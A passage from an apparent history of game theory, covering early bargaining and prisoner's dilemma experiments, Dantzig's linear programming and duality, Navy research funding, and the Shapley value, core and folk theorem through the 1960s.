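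Later experiments on coalitions gave more support to one solution concept, the *core*, which is the set of outcomes that no group able to act on its own would want to leave. The three-person dollar game has no core, because some pair can always do better. In *An Experimental Test of the Core in a Simple N-Person Cooperative Nonsidepayment Game*, Ordeshook and Winer ran seventeen experiments in which three or five people chose a point on a plane by majority rule. Each person's money depended on how close the point was to his own ideal, and nobody could pay anyone else. If one voter's ideal is in the middle and the other four are in opposite pairs around it, any move away from the middle hurts him and at least one member of each pair. At least three of the five therefore oppose the move, so the middle is the core. They found strong support for the core in games that have one, but it was games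 without a core that had made the theory of coalitions difficult.

### Gambles, round numbers and the alphabet

In his essay Milnor also questioned the utility axioms. He thought them reasonable as advice about how to choose, but possibly unrealistic as a description of how people do choose. The French economist Maurice Allais had given evidence for this in 1953, when he asked people to make two hypothetical choices. The first was between

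- A: 100 million francs for certain, and
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

The second was between

- C: an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing, and
- D: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people chose A and D. If u(x) is the utility of x million, someone who prefers A to B has u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides and adding 0.89u(0) gives 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.1u(500) + 0.9u(0), which means the person should prefer C to D. No set of utilities is therefore consistent with preferring both A and D. Experimenters later found the same pattern with much smaller amounts of real money.

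The axioms describe people's choices better as an approximation than as an exact rule. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee worked out people's utilities from their choices among simple bets for real money, then used those utilities to predict choices among more complicated bets. They wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped" but generally went in the right direction.

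Thomas Schelling tested a different weakness in the theory. In Nash's game of dividing a dollar, any two demands that add up to the whole are an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one players will choose. Schelling asked 40 people to name a share of $100 on the same terms, without communicating, and 36 named $50. Fairness could explain that result, but not the answers to another question. Three people, labelled A, B and C, each had to write down the three letters in some order. They would win prizes only if all three lists matched, with $3 for the person whose letter came first, $2 for the second and $1 for the third. Alphabetical order favours A, yet 10 of the 12 people labelled B and 14 of the 16 labelled C wrote ABC. Schelling concluded that people coordinate on whatever stands out, which depends on details that a table of payoffs omits. His prizes were hypothetical, and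 he called his sample unscientific.

In 1960 the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker had pairs of subjects bargain for real money over a price and a quantity, and varied how much each subject knew about the other's profits. The more the bargainers knew, the more often they chose the quantity that maximized their joint profit, and the more often they split the profit equally. They also made fewer mistakes when a slightly wrong quantity cost them more. This finding is a reason for caution about the results of Alchian and Williams, who had played for pennies.

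### From one pair to thousands of players

By 1960 several experimenters had found little cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and rejected Luce and Raiffa's conjecture that reasonable people will cooperate if the game goes on long enough. Lave got more cooperation with other techniques and defended the conjecture in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960). He attributed the disagreement to differences in method between economists and psychologists, who wanted to learn different things from the game. Two years later Shubik had a class of Yale seniors play six simple games and compared the results with four solution concepts. The results, reported in *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules*, seemed to favour the noncooperative equilibrium. The early evidence was therefore mixed, and an experimenter could get more or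 less cooperation by changing the design.

In any of these games, a player may depart from equilibrium because they expect the opponent to do so. *Facing the Grim Truth* rules out this explanation. Subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they know will follow Nash's strategy from 1950, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. If the chance of another round stays the same, a player should either cooperate throughout or defect from the start. Some subjects cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the end was near. Others went back to cooperating after they had defected, which only lost them money because the computer kept defecting. In a later version of the study, 1 to 3 per cent of the subjects made no mistakes, and 3 to 8 per cent played correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

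The largest experiment on games played only once is close to the one Nash proposed to Flood and Dresher. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, recruited 4,900 people online and gave each person 20 games in which each player chose between two moves. They changed the opponents after every game and gave no feedback. They collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 different games, 17 times as many games as in the largest earlier collection.

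Zhu and colleagues scored each theory on a scale from 0 per cent, for a model that guesses at random, to 100 per cent, for a neural network that learns to predict choices directly from the payoffs. Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent. This means that the theory closed about a quarter of the gap between guessing and the best available prediction, not that people played the equilibrium a quarter of the time.

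A model with three changes scored 82 per cent. Its players dislike risk, they assume that their opponents choose at random, and they make mistakes, more often when the mistakes are cheap. The probability of choosing move A over move B is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is the average utility the player expects from a move and η measures how accurately the player responds to the difference. With η = 1, a player who expects one more unit from A chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and one who expects three more units chooses it 95 per cent of the time. As η grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the better move, as Nash assumed.

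When Zhu and colleagues let accuracy and depth of reasoning vary from game to game, the score rose to 97 per cent. People chose less accurately in games that were harder to think through, for instance because finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people also took longer on the harder games and were less sure of their answers, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

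Defenders of the theory can fairly object that these results concern players' first attempts. In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, an economist complains that critics often reject the theory of rational play for failing to predict things that it does predict. Zhu and colleagues tested Nash's rationalistic interpretation, in which players work out the equilibrium by reasoning, but not his mass-action interpretation, in which large populations learn from experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, experience can reduce cooperation almost to zero among people who play a single round with each new partner.

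A single round of Flood and Dresher's game is easy by Zhu and colleagues' standard, because defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does. Over a hundred rounds, a player can reach the same conclusion only by reasoning back from the last round to the first, and Nash said in 1950 that nobody would manage this.

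## Navy money, Princeton and the success of linear programming

In the early 1950s, neither the Air Force's problems nor the first experiments gave game theorists much reason for confidence, but the closely related field of *linear programming* was already finding users. Linear programming, the search for the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, began in the Pentagon in 1947. Its main theorem is closely tied to the minimax theorem, and the Office of Naval Research paid the same group at Princeton to study both subjects. The two fields overlapped so much in mathematics, people and patrons that comparing them can help explain why game theory took so long to find users.

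### Planning the Air Force by calculation

During the Second World War, the Air Staff turned each war plan into a schedule of units, training, supplies and repairs. Its offices worked one after another, each relying on figures from the offices before it. The process took about seven months, according to *Linear Programming and Its Progeny* (Dantzig 1966). George Dantzig, a mathematician, had taught Air Force staff to do these calculations. When he was looking for a university post in 1946, his Pentagon colleagues tried to keep him by challenging him to mechanize the work.

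Dantzig started from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of the American economy, which shows how much each industry needs from the others. Leontief assumed that each industry makes one product in one way, so a planner has nothing to choose. Dantzig allowed for many alternative activities, each with fixed proportions of inputs and outputs.

Dantzig then needed a way to choose among the possible plans. *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig 1981) gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, which can be done in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far too many for any computer to compare one by one. Military planners had therefore never stated a goal in mathematical form and instead followed ground rules from their superiors. By mid-1947 Dantzig had replaced these rules with a single quantity to maximize or minimize.

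In June Dantzig visited the economist Tjalling Koopmans in Chicago, expecting economists to know how to solve such problems. They did not, so he looked for a method himself. He confirmed in the INFORMS interview *George Dantzig* that he proposed the *simplex method* that August. The Air Force named his group Project SCOOP, for Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs.

### An airlift as a linear program

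The Berlin airlift was an early case for SCOOP. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin, and the Western allies supplied the city by air. Weintraub reports that the operation took 14 per cent of the US Air Force's budget. Marshall Wood and Murray Geisler of SCOOP worked out the resources the airlift would need to meet given targets.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the simplex method would plan an airlift. Suppose that a large plane carries 10 tons and a small one 4. The airfield can handle 100 landings a day, and the mechanics can work 180 hours. Each flight by a large plane requires 3 hours of maintenance, and each flight by a small plane requires 1. If the large planes make x flights and the small planes y, the planner wants to

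maximize 10x + 4y, subject to x + y ≤ 100 and 3x + y ≤ 180, with x and y at least 0.

On a graph, the plans that meet these constraints fill a four-sided figure. Because everything is linear, one of its corners must be a best plan. The simplex method moves from corner to corner for as long as the total improves:

- It starts with no flights and adds large planes, which carry the most, until the maintenance hours run out. This gives 60 large flights and 600 tons.
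- Giving up one large flight frees enough hours for three small ones, which gains 2 tons. The method repeats this exchange 20 times, until the landings run out. The plan is now 40 large flights and 60 small ones, which carry 640 tons.
- With no landings to spare, another large flight can make way for only one small flight, which would lose 6 tons. The method stops.

We can prove that no plan carries more than 640 tons by assigning a value, in tons of cargo, to each landing (u) and each hour of maintenance (w). We set these values high enough that the resources used by any flight are worth at least as much as its cargo, so u + 3w ≥ 10 for large planes and u + w ≥ 4 for small ones. No plan can then carry more than the total value of the available resources, which is 100u + 180w. This limit is lowest when u = 1 and w = 3, which gives 100 + 540 = 640 tons, so the 640-ton plan is the best one.

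The search for the lowest such limit is a second linear program, the *dual* of the first. The *duality theorem* states that if a linear program has a best value, its dual has the same best value. The dual prices also measure the gain from one more unit of each resource. In this example, one more hour of maintenance would add 3 tons and one more landing only 1 ton, so it would be better to hire mechanics than to enlarge the airfield if the two cost the same.

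### Von Neumann sees a game

Dantzig went to Princeton on 3 October 1947 to ask von Neumann how to solve such problems. When Dantzig began to explain the Air Force's model at length, von Neumann told him to get to the point, so Dantzig put the problem on the blackboard in under a minute. Von Neumann said "Oh that!" and lectured for an hour and a half on the mathematics of linear programs, on which Dantzig had found nothing in the literature. Seeing Dantzig's astonishment, he explained that he had recently finished a book on games with Morgenstern and was guessing that the two problems were equivalent. The story comes from Dantzig, who wrote it down more than thirty years later. But von Neumann's proof of the minimax theorem in the 1944 book rests on linear inequalities, so he had good reason to recognize the problem.

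The train chase shows the connection. Let Moriarty go to Dover with probability p₁ and to Canterbury with probability p₂. He wants the highest average payoff, v, that he can be sure of at either station. His problem is to

maximize v, subject to 100p₁ − 50p₂ ≥ v and 100p₂ ≥ v, with p₁ + p₂ = 1 and neither probability below 0.

The first inequality covers the case in which Holmes goes on to Dover, and the second the case in which he gets off at Canterbury. Both are linear in p₁, p₂ and v, so this is a linear program. Holmes chooses his own probabilities, q₁ and q₂, to hold Moriarty to the lowest possible average, w. His problem is to

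minimize w, subject to 100q₁ ≤ w and −50q₁ + 100q₂ ≤ w, with q₁ + q₂ = 1 and neither probability below 0.

Holmes's program is the dual of Moriarty's. To see why, multiply Moriarty's first inequality by q₁ and his second by q₂, and add them:

v ≤ (100p₁ − 50p₂)q₁ + 100p₂q₂ = p₁(100q₁) + p₂(−50q₁ + 100q₂) ≤ w.

Holmes's probabilities serve the same purpose as the prices in the airlift, because they establish a limit on what Moriarty can get. By the duality theorem, the best v and the best w are equal, which is the minimax theorem for this game. Both are 40, with p₁ = 3/5 and q₁ = 2/5, as before. The same argument works for every table of payoffs. Turning a linear program into a game takes more care, because a program may have no feasible plan, or no limit on its total, while every finite two-person zero-sum game has a value.

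Von Neumann wrote up some of his ideas that November in a working paper, "Discussion of a maximum problem". *John von Neumann’s work in the theory of games and mathematical economics* (Kuhn and Tucker, 1958) lists it as nine unpublished pages. Dantzig wrote a proof of duality for his Pentagon colleagues in January 1948 but did not publish it because he regarded the result as von Neumann's. Most writers credit von Neumann with the theorem, and Gale, Kuhn and Tucker of Princeton with the first rigorous proof in print.

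### How the Navy chose its mathematicians

Mina Rees, who ran ONR's mathematics programme, had been Warren Weaver's assistant on the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel. When ONR invited her to Washington in June 1946, she doubted that mathematicians would want military money in peacetime. In *The computing program of the Office of Naval Research, 1946-1953*, Rees recalls travelling widely to ask senior mathematicians what kind of programme they would like and whether they would take part. She settled on "first-class mathematical research that was of long-range interest to the navy". Her staff were also to look out for useful results wherever they appeared.

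Pure mathematicians feared that applied work would now grow at their expense, and Rees did not want to divide the profession. Yet in January 1948 four-fifths of her yearly spending still went to applied mathematics and computing machines, according to a notice she published that month, cited in Kjeldsen (2003), *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II*. More than a third of the contracts had theoretical aims, so those contracts must have cost less on average.

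In November 1948 Emanuel Piore, who directed the division that included mathematics, reported in *Investment in Basic Research* that the division was spending about $20 million a year. Mathematics had received 8 per cent of the division's money in the previous fiscal year, which would be roughly $1.6 million at the same rate of spending. Outside nuclear physics, the average project cost about $20,000 a year. Only three of the division's 500 or so university projects were secret.

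ONR received about three times as many worthwhile proposals as it could afford. Its staff considered each project's scientific merit, the researchers' ability, the training it would give young researchers, the university's experience in the subject, and the likely value to the Navy. For pure mathematics, a committee of the National Research Council, a civilian scientific body, reviewed every proposal. ONR still consulted such a committee three years later, when Physics Today's *Theoretical Mathematics* (1951) announced a few small contracts, mainly for promising young mathematicians.

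### Tucker's rash remark

Albert Tucker came to linear programming by accident. He had worked on topology before the war and was having trouble getting back to it. In the spring of 1948 he ran into Dantzig, who was in Princeton to ask von Neumann which university should study the mathematics of linear programming. Dantzig took five minutes to introduce the subject, using the problem of shipping goods between many places at the lowest cost. Tucker said it seemed connected with the mathematics of networks, which he had studied in the 1930s. In Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985), a collection of interviews, he recalls that this "rash remark" made him director of a project. The Air Force had no research office then, and ONR already had a contract with the Princeton mathematician Solomon Lefschetz, so the quickest way to start was to add Tucker's work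 to that contract.

Rees remembered a more deliberate beginning. In a passage Kjeldsen quotes, she says that her staff saw how Dantzig's results could reduce the Navy's logistics costs and told the admiral in charge. He was so enthusiastic that he called a meeting of all the senior officers concerned with logistics, and ONR set up a separate Logistics Branch. Both accounts can be true, since Tucker's explains why the money went to Princeton and Rees's explains why it kept coming until the project ended in 1972.

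Tucker hired two graduate students, David Gale and Harold Kuhn, for the summer of 1948. They read the 1944 book and von Neumann's working paper, and by the end of the summer they had established how games and linear programs correspond. Gale later wrote his thesis on the two subjects. Shapley and Nash also worked with Tucker as graduate students around that time, and Martin Shubik took part in the project from the economics department. Kuhn told Kjeldsen that the Navy's money paid for summer salaries, conferences, visitors and travel. Much of the group's work on games appeared in *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, a series from Princeton's press. ONR paid for about half the papers, and RAND's staff wrote the rest.

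### Hotelling's objection and the Chicago conference

Dantzig presented linear programming to the Econometric Society in Wisconsin in 1948. When he finished, the statistician and economist Harold Hotelling stood up, said "But we all know the world is non-linear", and sat down. While Dantzig tried to think of an answer, von Neumann replied for him that people should use the method if their application satisfied the axioms, and not otherwise. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) tells the same story in its memoir of Dantzig.

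Dantzig later admitted that Hotelling was right that the world is nonlinear, but he found that linear inequalities could approximate most of the nonlinear relations in planning. For example, if mechanics work more slowly after eight hours, a planner can treat normal hours and overtime as two resources with different productivity.

In 1949 Koopmans organized the first conference on linear programming in Chicago, where he worked for the Cowles Commission. Tucker, Kuhn and Gale spoke about games and linear programs, and Wood and Geisler about the airlift. Kenneth Arrow, Paul Samuelson, Herbert Simon and Leonid Hurwicz also contributed. Some of these economists had admired the theory of games without taking it up, but linear programming suited their training because it was a maximization problem and its dual gave them prices.

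### Why linear programming found users first

Linear programming did not solve the problem the Air Force had wanted it for. By the spring of 1948, SCOOP's staff had concluded that a detailed plan for the whole service would be too large for any computer they could expect to have. They turned to what Dantzig calls "triangular models", which worked in stages, much as the wartime offices had, and produced a workable plan that might not be the best. Without other uses, linear programming might have disappointed its patrons much as game theory did.

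The military could also use linear programming for smaller decisions that it had to make anyway, such as those about contract bids, crew training, aircraft overhauls and airlift routes. But when RAND's mathematicians made a game smaller, they usually had to leave out some options that a real enemy could still use.

A planner also needs to know much less than a player. Like Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, the airlift planner can count tons and hours without considering what an opponent wants. I think this is the most important difference, because better computers could not have removed it.

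Dantzig's simplex method also mattered because it worked, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it also solves two-person zero-sum games once somebody has written out the table. The difficulty with games is the size of that table. Each row is a complete plan, so the table grows with the number of plans, as it did in the ten-day air war. By contrast, a planner assigning 70 men to 70 jobs needs only 4,900 variables, one for each pairing of a man with a job, and 140 constraints. The simplex method can then find the best assignment while examining only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

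Military money also helped make the simplex method practical. The armed services paid for research at the National Bureau of Standards on electronic computers and on ways to solve linear programs. Around 1952 a group there compared the simplex method with a scheme of von Neumann's and one by the mathematician Theodore Motzkin, and the simplex method clearly performed best. Dantzig had assumed that no more constraints than necessary would meet at a corner, since a coincidence seemed so unlikely. When his Air Force branch tested practical problems, every one of them broke this assumption. He and others then changed the method so that it could not repeat the same steps endlessly at corners where extra constraints met.

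In 1949 the mathematician C. B. Tompkins, who directed another ONR logistics project, warned officers at the Naval War College that the application "will not be fast" and that most naval officers would not hear of it for several years. His lecture was reprinted in Naval Research Reviews (1950). He was too cautious about business, where Abraham Charnes and William Cooper began applications in 1951. According to Dantzig, practical uses soon dominated. A company can test a new shipping schedule by comparing its costs with last year's, but an air force cannot test a solution to a war game without fighting the war.

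The military-funded journal *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly* published articles on both linear programming and game theory. According to EconPapers, its first issue, in 1954, included an article on using linear programming to evaluate bids and another on "Blotto" games, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. Game theory also had a reasonable chance of gaining a place in operations research, which universities were turning into an academic subject after the war. The physicist Philip Morse promoted both linear programming and game theory in the field and included games in his early courses at MIT.

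Even so, game theory found fewer applications than linear programming. A leading operations research textbook concluded in 1957 that "very little has been accomplished by way of applying" game theory. In 1979 George Lindsey, reviewing the field at an international conference, still called direct applications rare, though he thought the theory had given some insight into competition. Kjeldsen quotes both assessments, and also two historians who wrote that game-theoretic methods had "proved very valuable" in operations research. The textbook and Lindsey seem more reliable on this point, since they were judging methods that their own profession taught. Linear programming had critics too. In 1956 W. N. Jessop complained that many papers on it came from "sheer exuberance" and had nothing to do with any real situation, but he was objecting to too much theory in a field that already had users.

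Two earlier discoveries suggest that good mathematics was not enough to start a new field. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich proposed at length what was later called linear programming. Soviet planners neglected his proposal, and his paper became known only in 1959, after Western researchers had developed the field without it. Also in 1939, William Karush proved in his master's thesis much the same theorem about nonlinear optimization problems that Kuhn and Tucker published in 1950. Karush's thesis belonged to an older branch of mathematics, in which the result did not seem important, and he did not publish it. Kjeldsen points out that Kuhn and Tucker's version immediately launched the field of nonlinear programming.

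### What this did to game theory

Game theory deserves some credit for the success of linear programming. Dantzig had the simplex method before he met von Neumann, but von Neumann taught him about duality. Kjeldsen argues that the connection with game theory also turned linear programming from an Air Force calculation into a subject that university mathematicians wanted to study.

The best-established part of game theory, which covers two players with exactly opposed interests, became a special case of optimization. Each such game could be written as a pair of linked linear programs, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had insisted that a game is not an ordinary maximum problem. Anyone who could write out the table of payoffs could then solve the game with the simplex method, so someone who needed only the solution no longer had much reason to study game theory further.

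The rest of the theory did not reduce to linear programming in this way. Cournot's two firms each try to maximize their own earnings, and one firm's gain is not the other's loss, so neither firm's problem is the dual of the other's. Game theorists were left with games of this kind and games with more players, for which they had fewer agreed answers and no general method of computation. In 1964, fourteen years after Nash had proved that equilibria exist in such games, Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson used a relative of the simplex method to find them in two-player games in which the players' interests need not be opposed.

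## The small community that kept the theory going, 1950 to 1975

After 1950 only a small group, most of them mathematicians, worked on games with more than two players or with partly shared interests. Weintraub notes that their first meeting place was Tucker's seminar at Princeton. Princeton University Press published four volumes of *Contributions to the Theory of Games* between 1950 and 1959 and a sequel, *Advances in Game Theory*, in 1964. Shapley went back to RAND in 1954 and stayed for more than twenty-five years. Robert Aumann, a mathematician with a doctorate from MIT, moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1956. With Michael Maschler and Bezalel Peleg, he built up the main centre for game theory outside the United States.

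Much of the group's work circulated informally. In March 1953 Shapley stated two conjectures at a conference in Princeton, and the only record was duplicated notes that Kuhn edited. The mathematician William Lucas was still working from those notes fourteen years later, when he refuted both conjectures with a five-person game in *A Counterexample in Game Theory* (1967). Reinhard Selten later recalled that a three-week workshop in Jerusalem in 1965 had only seventeen participants, including nearly all the important people in the field.

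Citations also suggest a small field. Giocoli reports a count by Oehler, who found 63 citations of Nash's 1950 note in the eighteen years from 1966 to 1983, and 50 of von Neumann's 1928 paper. Luce (1988) reports that more than 1,360 publications since 1966 had cited *Games and Decisions*, the survey he wrote with Howard Raiffa, and 1,110 had cited *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The survey was thus cited about as often in an average year as Nash's note was in eighteen. The comparison is a little unfair to Nash, because Luce's figures cover about four more years and Oehler's leave out Nash's longer 1951 article. Even so, Guillermo Owen's widely used game theory textbook mentions Nash equilibrium only twice, and not at all in its last three hundred pages.

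Most of the group worked on coalitions. Luce and Raiffa reported in *Games and Decisions* (1957) that most authors thought duopoly, labour disputes and trade negotiations were cooperative games, if they were games at all. Their survey has four pages on equilibrium among more than two players and about ninety-five on coalitions.

### The Shapley value

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered families of possible ways to divide the gains from a cooperative game. Shapley wanted a single figure for what each player could expect, and he published his answer in 1953 in the second volume of *Contributions*.

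Suppose a seller owns a painting that is worth nothing to her. Ann would pay up to $90 for it and Bill up to $60. The seller and Ann can gain $90, the seller and Bill $60, and all three $90, since there is only one painting. No other group can gain anything. Now suppose the three arrive one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives whatever he or she adds to the total.

| Order of arrival | Seller | Ann | Bill |
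|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, Ann, Bill | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Seller, Bill, Ann | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Ann, seller, Bill | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann, Bill, seller | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Bill, seller, Ann | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Bill, Ann, seller | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 25 | 10 |

The averages are the *Shapley value* of the game. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the players share the whole gain, players in identical positions get equal amounts, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and if the players take part in two separate games, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of his values in the two.

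In 1954 Shapley and Shubik used the Shapley value to measure voting power. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the votes, and a motion needs more than half. If they join the supporters one at a time, the largest shareholder casts the deciding vote in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others does so in one, so by this measure the holder of 1 per cent has as much power as the holder of 49 per cent.

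### The core and competitive markets

In the painting example, the seller and Ann could object to the Shapley value because it gives them $80 together, when they could have $90 without Bill. The core contains only divisions to which no group can object in this way. The seller and Ann must together get at least $90, so Bill gets nothing. The seller must get at least $60, because otherwise she and Bill could both do better by trading with each other. In the core, then, Ann buys the painting for between $60 and $90.

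These are also the competitive prices, at which exactly one person wants to buy. Without Bill, any price from zero to $90 would be in the core. A third buyer willing to pay $85 would narrow the range to between $85 and $90. Edgeworth had argued in 1881 that competition narrows the range of possible bargains as the number of traders grows. In 1963 Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version for economies in which people exchange goods. As one adds copies of every trader, the core shrinks until only the competitive outcomes are left. A year later Aumann showed that the core and the competitive outcomes coincide exactly in an idealized market with so many traders that none matters individually.

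Game theory's best link with mainstream economics in the 1960s was its derivation of competitive prices from bargaining among groups in large markets, without assuming that anyone takes prices as given. But the result also gave economists a reason to carry on as before, since those who studied large markets could work with prices and ignore the bargaining.

### A game with no stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had hoped that every cooperative game would have a stable set, a set of divisions in which none dominates another and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it. If there are only three outcomes, and x dominates y, y dominates z, and z dominates x, no stable set exists. It cannot contain two of the outcomes, because one would dominate the other. It cannot contain only x, because nothing in it would dominate z, and the same problem arises with y or z alone. Cycles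 also occur when three people divide a dollar, but in that game other divisions are available to complete a stable set.

Lucas found a game with no stable set by studying smaller games with peculiar stable sets. He adapted the methods he had used for an eight-person game, which he describes in *Games with Unique Solutions That Are Nonconvex*, and described the new ten-person game in a RAND memorandum in November 1967. *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (Lucas 1968) then gave the full proof.

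Lucas's game does have a core, which gives some idea of how its players might divide their gains. But *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* shows that some games with fourteen or more players have neither a core nor a stable set. Lucas's game also mattered to economics, because Shapley and Shubik proved that for every game with a core there is a market with the same stable sets. Lucas's game therefore corresponds to a market with no stable set, in which ten traders exchange ten commodities.

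By 1968 von Neumann and Morgenstern's successors had moved on to other solution concepts. These included the core, the Shapley value, the *bargaining set*, which Aumann and Maschler published in 1964, and the *kernel*, which Morton Davis and Maschler published in 1965. David Schmeidler added the *nucleolus* in 1969. The field now had a community, with its own conferences and students, but its members did not share a solution concept, so it failed the first of the four tests for a paradigm.

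### The folk theorem

The theorists who studied repeated games had the same trouble with too many answers. Luce and Raiffa analysed a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 5, 5 | −4, 6 |
| Player 1 defects | 6, −4 | −3, −3 |

Luce and Raiffa noted in print that Nash's threat to defect forever can sustain cooperation in this game if the chance of another round is always high enough, or if the players do not discount later payoffs too heavily.

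The folk theorem extends this to many other results. In this game, either player can hold the other to −3 a round by always defecting. If another round is likely enough, the players can sustain any pattern of moves that gives them both more than −3 a round on average. They do so by threatening to defect for ever after any departure from it. For example, both might cooperate in every fifth round, while in the other four player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1 then averages 5.8 a round and player 2 loses 2.2. If the chance of another round is 85 per cent, player 2 still does better to go along with this than to lose 3 in every round.

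The folk theorem explains how people can cooperate without a contract, but it does not predict whether they will or on what terms. In the fourth volume of *Contributions*, in 1959, Aumann used repetition to connect cooperative and noncooperative game theory. He allowed groups of players to change their plans together, and showed that the outcomes that remain stable in the repeated game correspond to a version of the core of the game played once.

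### Luce and Raiffa's verdict

Luce and Raiffa wrote their book for social scientists and left out almost all proofs. They began it in 1953 at Columbia University, with support mainly from the Office of Naval Research. One publisher expected to sell 3,000 copies and another 7,000, but Luce reports that sales far exceeded both estimates. He thought the book had introduced many people to game theory, especially in economics and business schools.

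Those readers often found criticism of the theory. Luce and Raiffa recalled a "naive band-wagon feeling" that it had already answered many questions in the social sciences, or would within a few years. It had not, and many social scientists were disillusioned. Luce and Raiffa asked for patience, because new theories in physics often took decades to have an effect. They thought game theory had so far mattered more to applied mathematics, especially statistics, than to any empirical science.

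Luce and Raiffa called Nash equilibrium an "exceptionally important tool for the analysis of wide classes of economic games", but they did not think it could be a realistic theory of all noncooperative games. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated exactly a hundred times, both players defect in every round in every equilibrium. Luce and Raiffa said they would probably cooperate until some round in the nineties, and would punish early defections briefly to teach the other player to cooperate.

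Another of their examples has two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 4, −3000 | 10, 6 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 12, 8 | 5, 4 |

Both players get more if they play bottom and left than if they play top and right. But if player 2 plays left and player 1 plays top, player 2 loses 3,000. Let p be the probability that player 1 plays bottom. Left is better for player 2 only if 8p − 3000(1 − p) exceeds 4p + 6(1 − p), so p must be above 0.998. Player 1 can work this out, expect player 2 to play right, and so play top. Luce and Raiffa admitted that as player 1 they would hesitate to play bottom. They concluded that a theory of such games might need facts about the players' psychology, which nobody knew how to put into the mathematics.

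*Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality* (Zeckhauser, 2017), a tribute, describes game theory as "mostly lying fallow" until Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* appeared in 1957. That is reasonable for the social sciences, but by then mathematicians had already published Nash's theorem, the Shapley value and three of the four volumes of *Contributions to the Theory of Games*.

### Behavioural science, bargaining and peace research

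Game theory also spread to fields outside mathematics. Some of these fields produced new ideas about games, or at least readers who later had them, while others adopted only the vocabulary.

The Ford Foundation supported game theory as part of its programme in the *behavioural sciences*, its name for research on how people decide and act in groups. It gave RAND about two million dollars around 1950. From 1953, its grants brought game theorists at Chicago and Michigan into contact with psychologists and economists. Ford also founded the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, where Luce and Raiffa each spent a year working on their book. Ford's money funded few theorems, but it helped produce this book, a survey from which many outsiders learned the theory.

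Thomas Schelling was one of those readers. According to Zeckhauser, *Games and Decisions* first drew him to the subject, and he later said he would not have won his Nobel Prize without Raiffa. Luce and Raiffa had shown how a threat can change a game:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 0, −200 | 2, −300 |

If the players cannot talk, player 1 does best to play top whatever happens, and player 2 to play left, so they get 1 and 2 respectively. If they can talk and make binding agreements, player 1 can demand that player 2 play right, and threaten to play bottom otherwise. Luce and Raiffa thought player 2 would probably give in, and would therefore be wise to refuse to talk. But if player 2 stands firm, carrying out the threat also hurts player 1, who gets 0 from bottom instead of 1 from top.

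In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked how to make a threat believable. One way is to commit oneself in advance, for example by placing a "trip wire" across the enemy's path or by staking the nation's honour on the response. Schelling regarded most conflicts as bargaining, because even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome. In his account, deterrence means persuading an opponent with force one hopes not to use, so it requires skills that winning battles does not.

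Theorists later found exact ways to state some of these new ideas about games. Schelling had also hoped to turn game theory towards applications, but in a new preface in 1980 he judged that hope mistaken, because most game theorists had stayed "at the mathematical frontier". Policy journals, he wrote, had picked up terms such as "payoffs" but made little use of even the simplest theory. One editor had made him remove some two-by-two tables for fear of intimidating readers. Yet the idea behind the vocabulary mattered to John Strachey, a former British defence minister, who told Schelling that before reading the book he had never understood that conflict and common interest could be parts of a single structure.

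Anatol Rapoport, at the University of Michigan, used game theory to argue against the nuclear strategists. He had come from Chicago to the university's Mental Health Research Institute in the mid-1950s with a group that studied how teams perform under stress. This work grew into research on arms races and how to end them, and Rapoport became a leading opponent of Herman Kahn. Psychologists ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma throughout the 1960s, and Schelling credited the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* with an important part in developing the study of bargaining. Weintraub describes the theory in these years as becoming less a branch of mathematics and more a loose framework for studying self-interest and cooperation. Peace researchers used the prisoner's dilemma constantly and collected a great deal of evidence about it, but they had little use for the Shapley value or the core.

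### Animals that play games

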